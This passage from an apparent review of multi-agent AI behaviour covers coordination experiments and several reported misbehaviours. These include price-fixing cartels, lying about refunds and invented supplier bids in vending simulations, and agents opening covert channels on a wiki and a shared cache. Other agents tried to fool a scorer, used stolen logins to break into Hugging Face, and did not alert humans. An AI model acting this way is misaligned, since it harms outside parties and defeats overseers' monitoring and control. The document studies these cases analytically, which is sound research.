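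Having agents work separately is sensible when their tasks are independent, and it reduces conflict. But a low rate of conflict is poor evidence that a group is pursuing a common goal. In the server example, the agents that lost the backups did not conflict, because each stayed within its own part of the job.

Searching software for security flaws suits a divided group much better, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a forum and 15 open-source projects to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. However, about half of the group's discoveries lay outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Without those, the group found about five per million tokens, which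 Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods worked best as complements.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Agents need to work together when the decisive facts are scattered among them. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, while the facts known to only one member favour the right one. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know of three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows of only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore starts out favouring A by three strengths to one, although B leads by four to three once all the facts are counted.

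Anthropic ran 400 such tasks per model with groups of four. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Their discussions mostly failed to overcome the influence of the shared facts, which favoured the wrong option. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100 percent, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

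In other simulations, social pressure produced similar errors. Huang and colleagues found that repeated discussion could lead a group to adopt the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, later agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position.

Making agents more trusting would not solve this. It would help them believe a lone colleague who holds the decisive fact, but it would also make them more likely to believe one who invents a fact. Anthropic tested agents that had to make decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from its contradictions with the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while that of the Sonnet models fell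 to 62 percent.

### Copies that choose alike

Agents that run on the same model can interfere with one another by making the same choice. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to one another.

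Such habits can bring down a shared service when every agent has them, even though repeating a request is sensible for one agent whose job is waiting. In another experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

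Identical behaviour is weak evidence of a shared goal. An observer might conclude that the group wanted to disable the queue, but the agents may only have wanted their jobs done. Giving the queue enough capacity for every job would help test this, because in that case they would presumably stop sending requests, while a group that wanted to disable the queue would continue. Identical behaviour doesn't always benefit the agents either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy, all betrayed one another at once and sharply reduced their rewards.

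### Collusion over prices and computing time

In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents with a private channel plainly colluded over prices. One of them wrote in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. The matching prices on the public listings board are weaker evidence of collusion, because copies of one model might reach the same price by reasoning alike. A better test would replace one seller with a simple program that undercuts the rest. If the others punished it and later went back to high prices, they would be enforcing an understanding.

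Punishment matters because each seller has a reason to cheat. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product and all charge 15. They share the sale and earn about 1.67 each per round. A seller that charges 14.90 takes the whole sale and earns 4.90, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. It would have earned 16.67 over ten rounds by continuing to charge 15.

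Huang and colleagues ran almost exactly this game and let the sellers broadcast messages to one another. Their formal definition of collusion requires both unusually high profits and responses that deter cheating. But they counted any run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, which doesn't test for deterrence.

By this measure, collusion appeared in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. These samples are too small to show much about how the prompts affect collusion. If three collusive runs were spread at random among the ten runs with the last two prompts, all three would have the same prompt about one time in six. The results show that sellers sometimes raise prices together without being told to. Across the whole study,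 sellers often colluded despite warnings against collusion or unfairness.

Agents also formed alliances over computing time. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, compete for one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours were cheap, and then the price rose fivefold, beyond what any agent could pay. An agent that finished a stage could move one rival to the front of the queue. A used this move in four of six runs, always for C, and in several runs it explained that it was making an ally of C. When the move was free, the processor typically ran A, C, A and then C, which took up all 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 cheap hours and left none for B.

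The researchers count this as a harmful monopoly, and it was unfair to B. But under the ordinary queue, with no deal, all three agents would have run their first stages, using 18 hours, and the two cheap hours left would have been too few for anyone to finish. The alliance completed two jobs instead of none. When the researchers charged $80 for the move, the measured risk of monopoly fell, but so did the amount of finished work: in the typical sequence they describe, only A finished. Whether the alliance was a failure depends on a goal for the whole group, such as fairness or completed jobs, but each agent had instructions only to look after itself.

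### Training for competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, agents compete for much longer. Each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year, can write to its competitors, and tries to make the most money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices.

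Anthropic traced part of this behaviour to training. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the model's safety documentation, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but was worse at business. Andon Labs found that it no longer lied about refunds or tried to gain power over rivals. But it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices roughly twice as high from genuine ones. It also still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed to a deal with its competitors and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared once Anthropic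 removed the training is therefore not quite right.

The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, since the two model versions differ in many ways. One difference, which Andon Labs points out, is that Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to condense its records more than twice as often and may have forgotten more. At a lower setting it earned more, though still less than Opus 4.7, so some of the lost business may have come from poor memory.

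The model's reasons for behaving well were also fragile. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared a penalty, so it may not refuse in a market where it expects none. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics instead. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, which could have made it either more willing to break rules or more wary of hidden ones.

Newer models have not continued the improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Later in the summer, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*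 reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids to gain an advantage and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Counting broken truces doesn't measure harm directly. A seller that breaks a price agreement is an unreliable partner, but its customers pay less. Inventing a bid is easier to condemn because it deceives the supplier whatever happens to prices.

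### How much newer models have improved

Ten days before those reports, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioural audit. Its table of contents lists the multi-agent tests under capabilities, separately from the alignment assessment. The two results are compatible if the audit mainly tests how a model treats its users, while the Arena tests how it treats competitors when its instructions reward profit. An agent might also treat the Arena as a game where bluffing is allowed. Either way, a good audit score did not predict honest conduct in the Arena. Shen and colleagues similarly found that a model's ethics score when working alone did not always carry over to a group.

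Mythos 5's truces are the best evidence of progress, because the experimenters ran the same conflict many times with each model. They are strong evidence that capable agents need not escalate whenever their orders conflict. But every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, so its rivals were likely to reason as it did and accept a similar offer. A different model may take advantage of an agent that offers a truce. Repeating the experiment with mixed groups would show how much the improvement depends on having a similar opponent.

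The improvement is also uneven. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models at pooling scattered facts, but Sonnet 5 had the best record of sharing code. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow automatically from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately.

Some of the same skills may also make collusion easier. To end a turf war, agents have to work out what their rivals want, propose terms and keep to them, and sellers need the same abilities to maintain a cartel. According to Anderson, training agents to cooperate could make them too ready to adopt a group's goal, while training them to resist exploitation could make them less willing to give up their own goals or accept correction. Developers would need to test for both problems, for example by offering an agent one deal that ends a pointless conflict and another that benefits the agents at their users'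 expense.

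## What deployments and incident investigations show

In the experiments on conflict and collusion, researchers decided which agents could communicate. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart found ways to communicate and began to help one another. Nobody had designed these groups or given them a common task, so any aim the agents shared must have come from their individual tasks, their training or what they wrote to each other.

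### Answers on a dormant wiki

The earlier incident began in May. OpenAI had set agents to answer research questions against a time limit and allowed them to read web pages but not to write on them. Some found that they could edit DseWiki, a German programming site that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Four researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective later reconstructed what happened. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), they counted about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names that the agents had chosen for themselves. These totals don't establish how many agents took part.

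Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the agents began posting links on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. They left one another answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ".

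The backups show that agents adapted to protect something they all used, but that doesn't require a goal beyond their separate tasks. Drivers who use the same free car park may all object to its closure without having anything else in common. Simon found no record of leaders on the wiki, or of agents that harmed their own chances to help others, though both appeared in the July incident.

### From a request for help to an intrusion

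In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated, but they all fetched software packages through the same internal cache. On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the cache to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

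Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

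Most of the agents on this message board had tasks they probably could not complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. A given unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a given solved one.

### Who set the aim

OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness and had warned that any other approach would fail. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would search their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Their shared project became finding one method that would fool this scorer on every task.

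Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the intrusion. These agents all joined when recruitment was at its peak, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
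| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two investigations reached different conclusions about the intrusion's main purpose. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The overlap in the table may explain how investigators could disagree while working from much the same record.

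One can predict much of what the group did by assuming it aimed to fool the scorer on every agent's behalf. Nobody gave any agent that aim, so in this sense it was an emergent goal. But it was close to the agents' own aims, because each was trying to pass, each expected the same obstacle, and a general trick would help them all. This case is closer to that of the sellers who kept prices high than to one in which a group invents its own purpose.

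### How some agents came to direct others

Ten hours after the founder posted its request for help, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The successor reasoned that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often split the work and passed parts of it on. When Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

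The agent had a large budget, the founder's notes and a list of tasks. It could not compel anyone, but other agents mostly accepted its assignments. The arrangement resembles Smith's contract net, in which any node with work to hand out can act as a manager.

Leadership also changed with the project. The founder asked whether anyone had logins for Hugging Face, other agents took up the search, and different coordinators ran the intrusion once it was under way. The successor sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, hoping there might be one. When they found none, it seems to have lost interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. Most of the agents in the table joined without being told to, and only a quarter had an assignment as one of their reasons.

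The agents developed rules for sharing equipment. Only a file's owner could write to it, other agents could ask for a pause by writing HOLD, and any agent could VETO a proposal. In one case, a shared file and its owner both disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

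At other times the same rules failed. An agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that its shared code had changed despite its request for a pause, and suspected someone "reckless or malign". An agent also accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

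### A check that nobody ran

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up the scorer to read transcripts, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Several days of work by hundreds of agents was based on a mistake about how OpenAI would score them.

The group could correct other mistakes. When agents' working environments began to reset without warning, one agent blamed a memory shortage. The theory lost support after others reported resets with no shortage. Another agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and the rest soon saw that the prediction was wrong.

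The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and could not tell the others how it had done. A few volunteers left scripts behind to report on the scoring. One script captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, but this did not show whether anything read the transcripts.

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied disaster communication, observes that the agents increasingly agreed about the scorer without gaining any new evidence. They were repeating one reading of one paper. Signatures could verify who had sent a message, but not whether it was true. Similarly, in the vehicle-tracking networks of the 1980s, one node's false track could lead neighbouring nodes to search for the rest of it.

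The agents' false belief matters a great deal when inferring their goal from what they did. Wanting to pass the test explains their behaviour well, but only together with that belief. An observer who knew only that they wanted to pass would have expected them to submit their flags on 9 July and stop. To someone who didn't know their goal, their tampering with records and breaking into another company might have suggested that they wanted access for its own sake.

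### Objections, and what peers were doing

Agents often wrote that the intrusion lay outside their task, and a few acted on this. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using logins it had no right to use. A third wanted to email the owner of a dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The agent that vetoed it appears, from its name, to be the one that had found and shared working Hugging Face logins the day before the intrusion escalated.

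These misgivings rarely changed what the group did. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the intrusion began, more than 90 percent took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent that found an exposed private key posted a warning on the board, where the readers were other agents.

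One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have justified what they were inclined to do anyway rather than corrupted them. Participation climbed from about 20 percent once an agent had confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked. But the others learned from that agent's message both that their peers were attacking and that an attack could succeed, so the timing doesn't show whether peer influence caused the increase.

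### One agent, many copies or a crowd

Some agents were willing to damage their own chances, which agents that cared only about their own scores should not do. This is the best evidence that the group had become an agent in its own right. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably end those agents' runs. When one agent wanted to delay, another pressed it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds".

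The agents often thought they were sacrificing little, though. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One with a very large budget left agreed to stop early after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But the agent that had first suggested leaving scripts behind removed its own scripts minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great. This looks more like cooperation among agents with little to lose than complete devotion to the group. Having little to lose doesn't explain everything, since agents also gave away discoveries and working time for no benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding.

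Jørgensen and colleagues' test would require changing the group's circumstances and seeing how it responded. The ideal change, which nobody tried, would have been to send the agents a convincing message that no one read the transcripts. Agents that wanted to pass would then have submitted their flags, while a group that had come to want access to other companies' systems would have carried on.

In an accident on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the intrusion's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents returned to an earlier project against OpenAI's own systems, and a new coordinator emerged. A group agent might recover like this, but so might several hundred separate agents that each still had a test to pass.

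Another reading is that copies of one model independently reached the same conclusions. Agents had set up another, less popular board about five hours before the main one, and two of them separately invented personal mailboxes. Newcomers understood terse messages that would baffle an outsider. In May, an agent looking for a missing file had used somebody's exposed login to search Hugging Face, apparently without prompting from others. Shared habits explain why so many agents were ready to cooperate and to cheat. They explain the division of labour less well, because identical agents that never communicated could not have passed work down a chain or built on one another's partial results.

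The board's contribution can't be measured from these records because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used it. Comparing them with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found the board would show how many turned to Hugging Face on their own.

Simon prefers to treat the group as a crowd with "a distribution of responses", in which some agents led, some followed and a few refused or objected. This fits the changing leadership and the broken rules better than treating the group as a single actor. But nine in ten agents joined a risky project within hours, which seldom happens in human crowds. The similarity between the agents probably contributed.

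Wijk and colleagues also warn that their account may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They had too much material to read, so they relied on well over a thousand pages of analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The figures for message volume are fairly reliable, since the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent or to a script that an agent had written, but the labels for motives, including those in the table, are much less reliable.

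On balance, the record fits a crowd of very similar agents with a common interest, in which some projects became organised enough to be worth treating as single agents for a day or two. The group was fairly coherent in its aim but much less so in its execution. The agents broke into Hugging Face, but they did not achieve the purpose behind the break-in, because by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. OpenAI's statement that the collective achieved its objectives is therefore only partly true.

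### Whether such groups grow more ambitious

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that improvised channels will make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. Anderson makes a more specific prediction, that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He gives three reasons:

- *Formation.* An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to recruit others.
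- *Drift.* If agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give their holders more reason to seek influence, and so spread further.
- *Selection.* When people or accidents break groups up, the ones that survive or re-form will be the most persistent and best hidden.

Anderson calls the evidence from the July incident mixed. The agents did look for others when they were stuck, as he would expect. But they were stuck because their tasks were broken, and passing a test is a modest goal. The agents on the wiki had an even more modest goal, since they were trying to get answers before their time ran out. When leaving a message takes almost no effort, a group can form around any common difficulty. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck mainly on ambitious goals. That may be true of well-designed tasks, but more capable agents will still get stuck on tasks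 that have no solution.

The evidence for drift is weaker. Over five days the agents moved from asking for hints to breaking into another company, Hugging Face, but they were still trying to pass the same test. Hugging Face was harmed even though their goal hadn't changed. Two-thirds of the agents in the table also had a broader interest in infrastructure and logins, and that interest could outlast the purpose it began with. A longer record might show whether it does.

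As for selection, OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones within days. Anderson presents this as persistence, but the agent that founded the main board did not know of any other, so no surviving group had carried a goal across the gap. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the research model was trained while agents were using such boards, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. If so, what persisted was a habit of the model. Anderson notes that selection could still act on habits if records of these incidents enter the training data of later models, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

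### Groups with no test to beat

Two public deployments offer a loose comparison. One is the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025. Its agents are built on models from different companies, and each has a computer and shares a group chat with the others. People choose the agents' goal. The first goal was to pick a charity and raise money for it, and the agents collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. They often lost time on ordinary tasks, such as sharing documents with one another. This shows that agents can keep to an assigned goal for weeks while coordinating rather badly. It is not evidence of an emergent goal, because the organisers had assigned the goal.

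*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for failures. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to use and misuse a handful of agents that had email, a chat server, persistent memory and control of their own machines. The eleven cases it reports include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, gave away private information, passed unsafe practices to one another and reported jobs as finished when they were not. Each failure involved a single agent or one agent influencing another, and none required the agents to share a goal.

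Neither deployment had anything like 1,200 copies of one persistent model stuck on similar problems, so they can't show that groups are safe when they have no test to beat. But they suggest that contact between agents isn't enough to produce a joint project like the one in July.

### Frequency and cause

An investigation starts from something that went wrong, so it can't show how often groups behave this way. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most about 6 percent of the agents OpenAI launched in July used the main message board. But the others include agents that never discovered the board, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

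Searches of the web give an even rougher idea. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds were only a handful of posts, many had not been independently confirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Companies also have records that outsiders don't. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of the wiki episode weeks before the public did.

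OpenAI's review of one of the training runs behind the research model comes closest to giving a rate. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The trend comes from one run of one model, and OpenAI identified the cases afterwards by using software to review the agents' written reasoning.

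Several possible causes were present at once in July: impossible tasks, long running times, a persistent model, a shared cache and messages from other agents. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to unofficial channels. This is plausible, but the problem may not be confined to OpenAI's training. Anderson describes an August 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and had used accounts created by other agents. He suspects that Anthropic trains its models to collaborate in a similar way. If it doesn't, the behaviour would need a more general explanation, such as agents learning that any available help improves their results.

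Researchers could separate these causes by rerunning the same tasks with one cause removed at a time. OpenAI has done a little of this. Giving a model the instructions and software that its customers' agents use could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that an agent's instructions matter. But the comparison measures how readily a model starts to misbehave, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after others had begun. A closer test would put agents with the safer instructions on a board where hundreds of other agents were already at work.

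## Who answers for what a group of agents does

Hundreds of agents took part in the July intrusion, some objected, and none told a person. People call cases like this "diffuse responsibility", a phrase that covers three different problems. Each agent may leave it to others to act. Investigators may be unable to work out which agent caused a failure. Or there may be no person or organisation that can properly be held responsible for the harm, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

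These problems can occur separately. If the planner, the coder and the tester lose the company's backups, the company may be able to tell from their logs exactly which of them went wrong and still not know whether any person is to blame. Its customers may also have a good claim for compensation even if nobody identifies the agent at fault.

### Leaving it to another agent

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people who overheard someone having a seizure were less likely to help if they believed that others could hear it too. A game called the volunteer's dilemma shows how this could happen even among rational players. If at least one player pays a cost *b*, every player gains *v*. When all *n* players choose to pay with the same probability *p*, each is indifferent between paying and waiting if

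(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *b*/*v*.

Suppose paying costs a fifth of what each player gains. With two players, each pays 80 percent of the time, and both fail to pay only 4 percent of the time. With ten players, each pays about 16 percent of the time, and nobody pays about 17 percent of the time. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that people in experiments do contribute less in larger groups, as predicted, but that researchers typically find no evidence that the group as a whole is less likely to act. For a group of AI agents, too, it matters most whether any of them intervenes.

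There is little evidence that language-model agents behave this way. The closest evidence comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, where teams were less likely than a single agent to check for harm and fix it. The problem did not fade as models improved. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help. Giving that job to one named coder worked better, as one would expect if each coder had been leaving safety to the others.

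But each coder also had a narrow task and could not message the other coders, so many may have just been following instructions. A cleaner test would give every agent the same full task and vary only the number of agents. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran 41,904 trials of classic psychological effects on language-model agents, but lists the bystander experiment as still to be done. Agents in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reproduced the human result, but their designers had built them to imitate human psychology.

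In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models problems along with a wrong answer that other AI models had supposedly agreed on. With two of these fictitious peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. This looks more like conformity than like waiting for others to act, because the peers recommended an answer, though Shehata and Li treat the two pressures as inseparable in their set-up.

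Intervening also uses an agent's resources, if only time and tokens. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether agents would accept a loss to protect one another. Each agent chose among options, one of which was secretly unsafe, and only its neighbour could find out which. Checking carried a fee and meant giving up an easy reward. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 99 percent of episodes when the fee was 0.15 points and in 4 percent when it was 0.40.

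In another version, Malenfant scripted the neighbour's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent making the choice. Checking benefited that agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, and Sol followed this rule almost exactly. Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of the cases where checking left it worse off, although in the original game it had checked only 6 percent of the time at a fee of 0.15. A model's willingness to intervene evidently depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the choice. Malenfant also tried groups of up to ten agents, and group size affected the models differently. But only one agent could discover each danger, so no agent could leave the job to another.

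Agents that refuse to do harm may still fail to report it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a whole organisation, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists and all the agents shared one reward. At every stage of training, at least 99 percent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But as training went on, agents became less likely to tell a human overseer about a takeover attempt or a cyberattack. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but did not test this. They also compared stages of training rather than groups of different sizes, so their results don't show whether having more colleagues makes an agent less likely to report.

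### Finding the agent at fault

Tracing a failure usually means reading a long log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* whether language models could take over this work. They built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures by 127 groups of agents trying to answer practical questions. Three experts marked the agent and the step at fault, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first judgements.

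Language models did much worse. At best, they named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time, when given the whole log at once, and found the right step 14.2 percent of the time, when shown one step at a time. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the right step.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because a run has many steps but only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in one half of the dataset, GPT-4o named the right agent 60 percent of the time and the right step 7 percent of the time, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful for patterns across many runs, since all three correctly identified the agent that failed most often. That helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it doesn't tell a customer which agent lost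 a particular file.

Later methods are considerably better. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on labelled failures. It named the right agent 81.0 percent of the time and the right step 63.3 percent, compared with 54.3 and 32.7 percent for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same test. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 72.3 and 50.0 percent. The ASCon results come from different runs than those in Who&When, so they don't directly measure progress since 2025.

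A high score can also mislead. If the labelled mistakes tend to fall at a similar point in each run, a program can score well by guessing that point without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore counts only the improvement over such guesses. Asking the agents is not a reliable alternative, because in the experiments reported in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about who was responsible had little connection with how they had behaved.

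### One failed run, three culprits

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "the agent at fault" can mean several things. Suppose the company asks its agents to cut the storage bill but keep 30 days of backups.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Writes "delete every volume that nobody has read for a week, then check that the website works", leaving out the limit |
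| 2 | Coder | Deletes five volumes without opening them, including vol-17, which holds the backups |
| 3 | Tester | Loads the website, as the plan says, and reports success |

The storage service keeps deleted volumes for 24 hours and then erases them. The next day the backups are gone for good.

The planner made the first error by writing a plan that omitted a limit the company had stated. The tester had the last chance to stop the loss, since it was the only agent running during the 24 hours when someone could still have restored vol-17.

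An investigator could instead ask whether removing each agent's mistake would have saved the backups. Suppose the investigator puts the limit back into the plan and runs the coder again. The coder still deletes vol-17, because the volume's name doesn't show what it holds. Skipping the tester's check changes nothing either, because the volume is already gone by then. Only cancelling the coder's deletion saves the backups, so the coder is responsible under this test.

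Under the definition behind Who&When, the planner would be to blame. Zhang and colleagues correct one mistake at a time, adjust the later steps so that they are correct too, and blame the earliest mistake whose correction leads to success. Once the plan includes the limit, they assume that the coder opens vol-17 before deleting anything. The replay doesn't correct the coder's steps, so the coder can make the same mistake again.

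Replays can also give different results, because a language model may act differently each time. If the coder spares vol-17 in six of ten replays with the limit restored, the planner's omission raised the chance of losing the backups from 40 percent to 100 percent. Both agents then share the fault, which a single label can't show. The three answers also suggest different repairs. The planner could pass on the company's request word for word, the coder could open a volume before deleting it, and the tester could try to restore a backup.

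### When no person seems to be at fault

Even with a perfect log, there may be no one who deserves blame. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised actions by AI systems during tests, and Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, observes that nobody has attributed those actions to either company or to the developers who set up the tests. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create responsibility gaps because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do.

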